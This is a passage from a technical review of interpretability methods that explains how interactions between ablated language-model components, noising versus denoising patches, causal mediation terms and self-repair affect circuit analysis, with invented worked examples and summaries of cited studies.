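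Carlson and colleagues point out that if g always increases, the mutations keep the same rank order in every genetic background, apart from measurement noise. The equivalent test in a network is to check whether removing C worsens the output more than removing D does in the intact model, but less once A is gone. If so, a curved scale cannot be the whole explanation. The same holds if removing C worsens the output when A is present but improves it when A is absent.

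A single pair of components often cannot provide this evidence. If removing either one lowers the output, whether or not the other is still present, some rising curve will always make the four measurements additive. The super-additive pair in the earlier table of invented values has logit differences of 4.0 when intact, 3.8 without A, 3.7 without B and 0.5 without both. Hidden values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit these measurements, with A contributing 1 and B contributing 2. A third component, C, can help test whether a shared curve is responsible. Suppose that removing C alone also leaves 3.7. With a shared curve, C would also contribute 2, and removing A and C together would leave 0.5. If it leaves 3.5 instead, A's relationship with B differs from its relationship with C.

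Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the curve directly where possible instead of fitting one. Interpretability researchers already know the curve from logits to probabilities exactly, and can remove it by reporting logit differences. Any interaction that remains must come from a step inside the network, such as an attention softmax, an MLP or a normalisation.

### The replacement value

Zero, mean and counterfactual replacement (a value taken from another prompt) move a component by different distances and in different directions, so in effect they apply different doses of damage. They can also disagree about whether two components interact. Suppose A and B each output 3 or 5 depending on the prompt, with an average of 4, and a later neuron outputs max(0, A + B − 4). On a prompt where both output 5, the neuron outputs 6. Ablating them gives:

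| Replacement | Output with one replaced | Output with both replaced | D(A) and D(B), each | D(A and B) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (3) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean (4) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero (0) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | −4 |

On real prompts, A + B is always between 6 and 10, where the neuron's response is a straight line. Setting both to zero pushes the sum below 4, past the bend in the response, and this produces the entire interaction of −4. That value correctly describes the network with A and B set to zero, but it doesn't describe how they combine on any real prompt.

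Mean ablation has a milder version of the same problem. Neither component in the example ever outputs the mean, 4. This doesn't create an interaction here because the neuron's response has no bend between the real values, but a bend there could. Vaidvanathan and colleagues avoid such averages by patching in activations from real corrupted prompts.

Counterfactual replacement gives each component a value it can normally take, but it can still create combinations that never occur in normal use. For example, if A and B always carry the same information, they might both be 3 on one prompt and both be 5 on another. Replacing only one of them gives the later layers a 3 and a 5 together, while replacing both gives them an ordinary pair. The interaction term then compares two normal states with two abnormal ones. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend taking replacement values from a corrupted prompt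 rather than using zeros or means, because this tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

Repeating the measurement with a different replacement is a useful check. Erramilli (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Tomography* for groups of heads in the IOI circuit, and the sizes of the interactions changed but their order did not.

### The set of inputs

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive how the choice of prompts affects an interaction. They study the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it, meaning the rest of the information that reaches later layers. If each of these were a single number, their result would be

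interaction = change in the component × average curvature of the later computation × change in the bypass

The two changes are the differences between the clean and corrupted prompts. In a real model they are vectors and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, but the reasoning is the same. If the prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small and so is their product. If the later computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

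On the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found substantial interactions when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, but nearly none when it only swapped the original two. When they moved a head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A study may therefore find little interaction just because its two prompts were very similar.

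The average interaction also depends on how often different inputs occur. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. On a prompt with both features, removing either one or both lowers the output by 1, so I is −1. On all other prompts the output is already 0, so setting a feature to zero changes nothing. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the average interaction is −p². With p = 0.05 that is −0.0025, which is small enough to overlook even though the detector works only by combining the two features.

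A researcher could instead fit an additive model to the detector's output across all the prompts. The best additive model explains 2p/(1 + p) of the variance, which is 67% when p is 0.5 and under 10% when p is 0.05. The Infinitesimal's newsletter article *Beneath the surface of the sum* simulates a similar case from genetics, a trait that is the product of two genes' effects. An additive model captures 80% of the genetic effect when the variants have a frequency of 50%, and 17% when the frequency is 5%. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is additive.

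Averaging can also hide interactions if A and B back each other up on half the prompts and form a chain on the other half, because the positive and negative interaction terms can cancel. Erramilli warns that an average over diverse prompts can blend several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately.

### The choice of components

A researcher can make an interaction between two heads disappear by treating them as one component. The super-additive pair above then becomes a single component whose removal worsens performance by 3.5.

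I(A,B) also depends on the components outside the pair. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce an output of 1, like the three copies of a gene in the earlier example. With C in place, I(A,B) is 0. With C removed, removing A or B alone still changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so I(A,B) is +1. The average over the two cases is +0.5. Dupic and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity in genetics, where some researchers measure effects from one reference genotype and others average over all backgrounds. The two descriptions fit the data equally well, and a simple formula converts one into the other, but they can give different impressions of how much interaction there is.

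Erramilli tested a more basic dependence, on the coordinates used to describe the network's activations. The test needs a network whose computation is already known, so Erramilli used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer and labels which coordinates of the residual stream hold each of the program's variables. Erramilli compiled three programs that read sequences of the symbols A, B and C. One reports a property of the current symbol and served as a control. The other two detect an A followed by a B, and one stores the answer as a number while the other stores it as a pair of True and False coordinates.

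Erramilli ran the programs on all 243 possible sequences, which gave 1,215 positions to predict, and described the activations in two ways. The native description includes every variable, including the finished "A then B" detector. The restricted description includes only the variables available before the program combines its inputs, such as the previous and current symbols.

For the control, an additive model predicted held-out positions with an R² of 1.0 under both descriptions. The detectors were also additive in the native description, because one coordinate already held the answer. In the restricted description, an additive model explained only about half the variance. Adding products of pairs of variables brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit identified the correct product, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B". So the same program is additive or interactive depending on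 whether the list of components includes the finished detector.

The figure of one half also depends on the inputs. Each of the three symbols appears about a third of the time, and the formula 2p/(1 + p) gives exactly 0.5 for p = 1/3. If A and B were rare, the additive model would have done much worse on the same program.

Predicting a coordinate does not prove that the network uses it, so Erramilli also intervened on the activations. Just before the final readout, he removed the coordinates that held the detector, and then wrote back a version reconstructed from the restricted description. The R² values show how well the network's output then matched the correct one:

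| Detector coordinates | Numeric program | True/False program |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ablated | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Additive reconstruction written back | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Reconstruction with products written back | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The output depends on the detector, and only the reconstruction with products fully restores the output. The test also showed that fit alone is a weak way to judge a reconstruction. For the True/False program, the additive reconstruction matched the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93 because it got the common "no" cases right, but it missed the rare "yes" cases that the output depends on.

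The R² of −0.51 is an example of an ablation artefact. Exactly one of True and False is normally switched on, but the ablation set both to zero, so the readout received a state that never occurs when the program runs. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average, but here it isn't good evidence that the ablated coordinates actively kept the output accurate.

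Erramilli's experiment shows that the choice of coordinates can decide whether a computation looks additive, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks, which come without labels. He also wrote the detector back only at the end of the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reconstruction would still work if more layers followed.

Many compiled networks are also unusual in having essentially no interaction between a component and its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in 99 of the 129 Tracr programs they tested. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch can therefore interact with something else only if a later operation combines the two, for instance by comparing two counts. Researchers often use compiled networks to test circuit-finding methods, so a method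 that ignores interactions could do well in those tests and fail on a trained model.

### What to report with an interaction

Erramilli recommends that researchers state the target, the components, the size of the intervention, the inputs and the intended use before they start measuring. For an interaction between components, readers need to know:

- **The output measure.** If it is a probability or an accuracy, the study should also give the interaction in logit differences. If the researchers fitted a curve, they should give its form and the interactions with and without it.
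- **The replacement value.** For a mean, this includes the prompts that went into the average. For a counterfactual, it includes the corrupted prompts and whether both components took their values from the same one.
- **The prompts.** The spread of I across individual prompts shows whether the average hides opposite signs.
- **The components and their background.** The study should explain why it divided the network as it did, and say which other components were intact when it measured the pair.
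- **The additive prediction.** Readers need the single damages as well as I, and any model with interaction terms should beat an additive one on ablations that the researchers did not use to fit it.

A recent case from protein engineering shows why the additive comparison matters. The developers of MULTI-evolve, a neural network that predicts the activity of proteins with several mutations, described it as learning epistasis (interactions between mutations). DeWitt Lab's *Additivity is all you need* (2026) reports that nobody had compared the network with an additive model. When the lab fitted an additive model to the same data, that model's predictions for the enzyme APEX had a correlation above 0.999 with the network's.

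## What patching a single component measures

Noising and denoising often give different results for the same component. Its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is clean under noising and corrupted under denoising.

### Three ways to combine two components

Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later step combines them into the network's output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three such steps, which they call gates. The table's noising columns show how far the output falls from its clean value, and the denoising columns show how far the output rises from its corrupted value.

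| Gate | Output | Noise A or B alone | Noise both | Denoise A or B alone | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 if A or B is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Noising one input of the OR gate doesn't change the output, because the other input still holds it at 1. Noising one component at a time therefore misses both inputs, even though the output depends entirely on them. Denoising one input of the AND gate doesn't change the output either, because the other input is still 0, so denoising one component at a time also misses both. Only the ADDER gives the same result for noising and denoising. Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for gates with more inputs, if the gate feeds the output directly, and use it to build a circuit search that combines both kinds of patch.

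Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The AND gate requires both inputs, so each is necessary but not sufficient. For the OR gate, either input alone is sufficient.

They illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding affects the answer, but of these, only denoising the neuron restores it. The model computed the neuron's clean activation from clean versions of everything before it, so copying it also carries over the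 effects of the head and the embeddings. A late component can therefore look sufficient because of what earlier components did.

### The four runs behind a patch

A general account has to allow for graded effects, because most components are not simple switches. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive such an account from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, from the part that does not. Here the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is a component M, and the outcome is the logit difference.

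Four runs are enough to describe M. Let Y(clean, corrupted) be the output when the network runs on the clean prompt but M has its activation from the corrupted prompt, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then:

- **Natural indirect effect.** NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted). This is the drop that noising measures.
- **Pure indirect effect.** PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). This is the gain that denoising measures.
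- **Mediated interaction.** INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves exactly the four terms of INT, so NIE = PIE + INT. Noising measures the component's effect plus an interaction, and denoising measures the effect without it. These invented logit differences show how much that can matter:

| Component | Clean run | Clean run, component noised | Corrupted run, component denoised | Corrupted run | NIE | PIE | INT |
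|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Q | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | +2.9 |

Q looks six times as important as P when measured by noising, but P looks 25 times as important as Q when measured by denoising. Both measurements are correct. Restoring P alone recovers most of the clean run's performance, but the rest of the network largely compensates when P is lost. The clean run depends on Q, even though restoring Q alone recovers almost nothing. The Name Mover head L9H9 in GPT-2 small behaves much like P. Its PIE on the IOI task is 2.58, the largest of any head, but its NIE is only 0.29.

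The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs also includes the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), which is what the rest of the network achieves while M keeps its corrupted value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT

For P this is 2.5 + 3.5 − 2.0 = 4.0. INT comes from the component and the rest of the network jointly. Noising includes all of it in the component's measured effect, and denoising includes none. Mean and zero ablation do not allow this decomposition because their replacement values do not come from a second prompt on which the researcher could run the reverse patch.

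The term "natural indirect effect" has an older meaning. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines it as the effect of changing only the mediator while keeping the input at its baseline. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, this is the denoising effect, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. In Pearl's terms, noising measures the indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted, with its sign flipped. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing a change flips the sign of its effects, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they may not in a nonlinear model.

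In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain treatment, and the treatment works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The treatment does nothing without aspirin, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin also does nothing without the treatment, the indirect effect is zero too. The treatment still cures the patient, and the entire effect comes from the interaction between the treatment and aspirin, as in the AND gate.

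### The bypass and the curvature bound

INT describes how a component interacts with its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. A transformer component always has a bypass, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream that entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP, it is the stream that the MLP reads, which also continues past it. Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and the bypass, so any nonlinear step there can make the effect of one depend on the other. Patching the entire stream at one layer and every position removes the bypass, but it no longer isolates a component.

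The earlier formula for this interaction multiplies the changes in the component and its bypass by the curvature of the later computation, and it follows from the same four runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the output as a function Ψ of the stream that M writes to. Let δ_M be the change in M's output from the corrupted to the clean prompt, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs correspond to adding neither change, only δ_M, only δ_B, or both to the corrupted stream, and the four resulting streams are the corners of a parallelogram.

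Both PIE and NIE measure the effect of adding δ_M. PIE measures it at the corrupted value of the bypass and NIE at the clean value. INT is therefore the amount by which the effect of δ_M changes as δ_B is added gradually. That rate of change is a second derivative of Ψ, taken once in the direction of M's movement and once in the direction of the bypass's movement. Averaging it over the parallelogram gives

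INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

where H̄ is the averaged matrix of second derivatives and the double bars denote length.

For inputs between 0 and 1, A + B − AB is a smooth version of OR, AB is a smooth version of AND, and A + B is the ADDER. Their mixed second derivatives with respect to A and B are −1, +1 and 0, and INT equals these values when both inputs move from 0 to 1. If the corrupted prompt lowers A and B only to 0.5, each input moves half as far, so INT shrinks to a quarter of its size, −0.25 for OR and +0.25 for AND. Each input to the AND gate then has an NIE of 0.5 and a PIE of 0.25, so denoising no longer misses either input.

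INT is zero if either the component or its bypass does not move. It is also zero if the output is the sum of one function of M's movement and another of the bypass's movement. Affine functions (linear plus a constant) always meet this condition, but so does the curved function A² + B², because only curvature that involves both movements produces an interaction. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so long movements and strong curvature allow a large INT but do not guarantee one. The formula requires a smooth Ψ. Softmax, normalisation and the GELU neurons in GPT-2 are smooth. Neurons with a sharp bend are not, but the conditions for a zero INT still apply to them.

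An early application to language models found little interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and altered versions with "he" in place of "she". It measured the ratio of the probabilities of two continuations, one about caring and one about screaming. For the ten heads in GPT-2 small with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, so INT was small. But swapping the pronoun changed the ratio by only about 25% on average, or roughly 0.2 in logits, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task. With a change this small, any interaction was probably small too, so the result is weak evidence about tasks in which the two prompts produce very different outputs.

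### How much the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by NIE and by PIE and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. On subject–verb agreement, where a model must choose between words such as "is" and "are", the correlation was 0.996. On IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Noising and denoising would therefore lead to nearly the same conclusions about agreement, but on IOI the choice between them partly determines which heads end up in the circuit. Prompts in agreement tasks often differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, which may keep the movements small, and therefore INT too.

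Neither ranking is better overall. When only the top 26 heads are kept, the size of the published IOI circuit, ranking by PIE leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, while ranking by NIE places some of the Backup Name Movers far down the list.

Agreement between the rankings doesn't show that they are right either. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, there is little INT and the rankings almost coincide. But a name is still repeated after the swap, so noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. It ranks one of these heads second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names instead.

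In networks compiled with Tracr, the two directions would usually agree, since most of these networks have almost no INT. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives other reasons to distrust Tracr networks as stand-ins for trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in Tracr networks are zero, and their features don't share directions the way features in trained models often do.

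Gupta and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 86 trained networks with known circuits, 85 of them based on compiled programs. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's. They also penalised any effect from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model. However, the two patched runs that define INT use the same kind of swap, so the networks may have inherited the programs' lack of interaction along with their circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in the compiled programs, not in these networks.

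### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that asking "would it still have happened without this?" fails to identify some causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their cases to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this test neither throw seems to have caused the damage. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

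The OR gate is a case of overdetermination. In a graded version, two neurons each push a later unit close to the top of its range, so removing one makes little difference. Mueller expected such cases to be common because networks contain a lot of redundancy, but acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated one in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add at least partly, so patching each one has some detectable effect.

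Preemption had already appeared in language models as backup heads. Suppose A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. B reads the prompt and A's output, and it outputs 0 while A is active and 0.7 when A is missing from a clean run. The model's output is A + B. Noising A lowers the model's output from 1 to 0.7, which understates A's importance but still reveals it. Noising B changes nothing because B already outputs 0 on the clean run.

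Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1, which reveals A's full importance. Denoising B changes nothing, because B's activation is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs. Patching in both directions, which works for the OR gate, therefore still misses a silent backup. Mueller suggests injecting high activations into normally inactive components as well as ablating active ones. That could expose B, though it requires choosing a value that B did not take on either prompt. The other remedy is to remove A and then retest the remaining components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a component by how much its ablation effect grows once a primary set of components is removed.

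Single patches can also miss a component whose effects are visible inside the network but cancel before the output. Mueller's analogy is a hiker who sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of the ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. An earlier study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of the model's logits, and found features in earlier layers that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

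Patching and ablation can disagree even when components are not redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that this can happen even when every contribution adds. Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two prompts, while deleting the component measures its whole contribution on one prompt. Suppose two components each contribute +2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the sign of their sum determines the answer. The corrupted run gives −2. Copying in either component's clean value raises this to +1 and flips the answer, whereas deleting either component gives −1 and leaves the answer unchanged. The components look sufficient but unnecessary, as in the OR gate, but neither affects the other and their interaction is zero. They appear redundant because only the answer is recorded, and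 because patching changes the sum by 3 while deletion changes it by 1.

### INT has the opposite sign for redundancy

INT and the interaction term I(A,B) are easy to confuse because each combines four measurements. For the OR gate they have opposite signs:

INT of A = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

I(A,B) = D(A and B together) − D(A) − D(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1

INT and I(A,B) both compare A's effect when B is clean, which is 0, with its effect when B is corrupted, which is 1. INT is the first effect minus the second, and I(A,B) is the second minus the first. In general, INT is the negative of the interaction term between a component and its entire bypass, so it equals −I(A,B) whenever B is the whole of A's bypass. Redundancy between a pair of components gives a positive I, so a negative INT suggests redundancy.

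INT does not determine I when B is only part of the bypass, or when B comes after A and reads its output. A simple chain, in which A passes its value to B and B passes it to the output, shows the difference:

| Arrangement | INT of A | INT of B | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| AND gate | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain from A to B to output | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Silent backup, B covers 0.7 of A's loss | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |

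In the chain, noising or denoising either component gives an effect of 1, so every INT is zero. Yet removing both components does only as much damage as removing one, so the pair is sub-additive. The silent backup has an INT of zero because its activation is the same on both prompts, but it has a large effect once A is removed. An INT near zero is therefore not evidence that a component acts independently. For example, L11H2, a Backup Name Mover in GPT-2 small, has an INT of only 0.002 but an interaction of +0.60 with the three Name Movers taken together.

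### Whether to remove the interaction

Noising can mix a component's own effect with an interaction, whereas PIE leaves the interaction out. Ranking by PIE therefore excludes components such as Q in the earlier table, which do little by themselves but which the clean run depends on. The only way to be sure of accounting for every interaction is to search through combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a result of its own rather than treating it as a nuisance to eliminate.

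They draw on an argument from epidemiology, where *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes mediated interaction as the same combination of four outcomes. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that this quantity can describe a real biological process. For example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so the effect through inflammation is an interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the gonads and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor who stops the exposure after the damage has begun can therefore still prevent the cancer but not the infertility.

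The IOI circuit gives some support to this reading of INT. Heads with the same role mostly have INT of the same sign, and the heads that detect the repeated name have a positive INT and a PIE near zero, as expected if their signal matters only when later heads can use it. However, other researchers had already worked out these roles by ablating heads in groups, so the test was whether INT matched known roles, not whether it could reveal unknown ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also caution that the heads in this circuit have unusually distinct functions. If a component had several functions, its INT would combine several relationships.

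The sign of INT is ambiguous even in this circuit. The Negative Name Movers, which write against the right answer, also have a positive INT, but their pairwise interactions with the S-Inhibition heads have the opposite sign to the interactions between the repetition-detecting heads and the S-Inhibition heads. A negative INT also doesn't identify what a component is redundant with. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers have a negative INT, but removing the Name Movers barely changes the effect of three of them.

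INT is still worth reporting, mainly because it takes little extra compute. A researcher who has noised all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a pair of prompts needs only another 144 patched runs to denoise them, and INT is the difference between the two effects for each head. A large value suggests that the head's importance depends on the rest of the network and that its rank could change with the direction of the patch, so the head is worth testing together with others. But the researcher cannot safely skip the heads with small values, because some of them are silent backups.

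## Redundancy and self-repair

### Three ways for an ablation to look harmless

Removing a component can do little damage even though the component contributes a lot to the output. Suppose component A promotes the right answer, and a researcher removes it while component B stays in place. Any of three arrangements could hide the loss:

- **Active redundancy.** A and B both support the answer all the time, as in the OR gate.
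- **Dormant backup.** B takes over only when A is missing, like the silent backup in the earlier example.
- **Standing opposition.** B always writes against A's signal. Without A there is less to oppose, so B relaxes.

These invented logit differences show all three. The intact value is always 2.0, and A always outputs 2.0. With active redundancy, a later step caps the sum of A and B at 2.0. With a dormant backup, the result is A + B. With standing opposition, other components add a fixed 1.5, and B outputs −0.75 times A's output. The last column shows how much further the result falls if the researcher removes A while freezing B (holding it at its intact value).

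| Arrangement | B when intact | B without A | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | I(A,B) | Extra damage from freezing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active redundancy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standing opposition | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

These arrangements can produce the same damage when A is removed and the same interaction term, but two other tests distinguish them. Removing B alone improves the output only under standing opposition. Freezing B while removing A does more damage than removing A alone only if B's response was offsetting the loss of A, which is what self-repair means. Active redundancy is not self-repair, because B does the same thing before and after A is removed.

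The small D(A) is more misleading with a dormant backup than under standing opposition. Under standing opposition, B cancels 1.5 of A's 2.0 in the intact model, so 0.5 is a fair measure of what A adds on balance. With a dormant backup, the intact model gets the full 2.0 from A, and 0.5 measures only what the backup fails to replace.

### Early measurements of self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they knocked out all three Name Movers at once and the IOI logit difference fell by only 5%. Later studies measured self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit, with the final normalisation held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit after the component is ablated, including any change due to later layers behaving differently. If the later layers only passed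 signals along or broke down, ablating the component should lower the logit by at least the direct effect.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found the opposite in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. In *The Hydra Effect*, they gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its outputs with those it produced on 15 other prompts, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

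McGrath et al. (2023) saw two responses when they ablated a layer of a language model. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. The second response came from the MLPs. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely answer, which the researchers called erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention response mattered more in early layers, and by layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

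The erasing MLPs appear to suppress the answer even when nothing is ablated, and attention layer 20 appears to be a backup. But a layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so layer 20's could also have risen because one of its heads suppressed the answer less after the ablation. Ablating and measuring whole layers cannot distinguish these two explanations for layer 20.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved to single attention heads and ordinary text. They ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for many of the models. If a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token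 to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and identified two that contribute.

The first is the final normalisation, called LayerNorm in many models. A head that promotes the right answer often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the residual stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If r is the stream's size before the ablation divided by its size afterwards, and no other component responds, then

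change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and r is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rescaling affects a logit difference less because the difference is smaller than the logit itself. In the IOI task, where the average logit difference is 3.56, the same rescaling would add only 0.07.

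How often the residual stream shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head mattered most, the stream shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of LayerNorm at around 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the ablated head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also capped the value for each token between 0 and 100%. The figure is therefore evidence that LayerNorm contributes to self-repair, but not a reliable measurement of how much it contributes.

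In the second mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, individual neurons that normally suppress the right answer suppress it less after an ablation. This was usually true of the neuron that compensated most when they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Because the responsible neurons differed between prompts, and many others made small changes that partly cancelled, Rushing and Nanda did not give the overall share of self-repair due to anti-erasure.

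They think ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. Components differ so much in importance that the main ones usually stand out even when their measured importance has a large percentage error. Ablation is more likely to mislead for components near the cutoff, and on narrow tasks where other components compensate almost completely.

### Ablation as a dose

An ablation shows how a later component behaves only when a signal is present and when it is gone, so a component that switches on when the signal disappears can look identical to one that changes in proportion to the signal. To tell these apart, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that most apparent self-repair comes from connections already active in the intact model.

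Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether a factual statement was true or false. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The output measure was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on this margin. They call these neurons the core.

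If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on the statement's partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Any replacement value v can be converted into a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

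For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, with doses scaled so that +1 is the statement's own activation and −1 is its partner's. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the partner's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 5 is a dose of +0.5 on the true statement, but it would be a dose of +5 if the two activations were 4.2 and 3.8.

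Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in their data. When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of statements, the new value is about equally likely to come from a statement with the same verdict, which changes little, or from one with the opposite verdict, which reverses the signal. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from these uncontrolled doses. They did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiments on ordinary text, so it is still unknown how much of the noise this explains.

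To measure how a later part of the network responds, they nested a second patch inside the first. The parts were directions, meaning single neurons or similarly small pieces of an attention head or MLP that always write the same vector with varying strength. For a direction r:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, measured from the partner's own clean value, and save r's activation.
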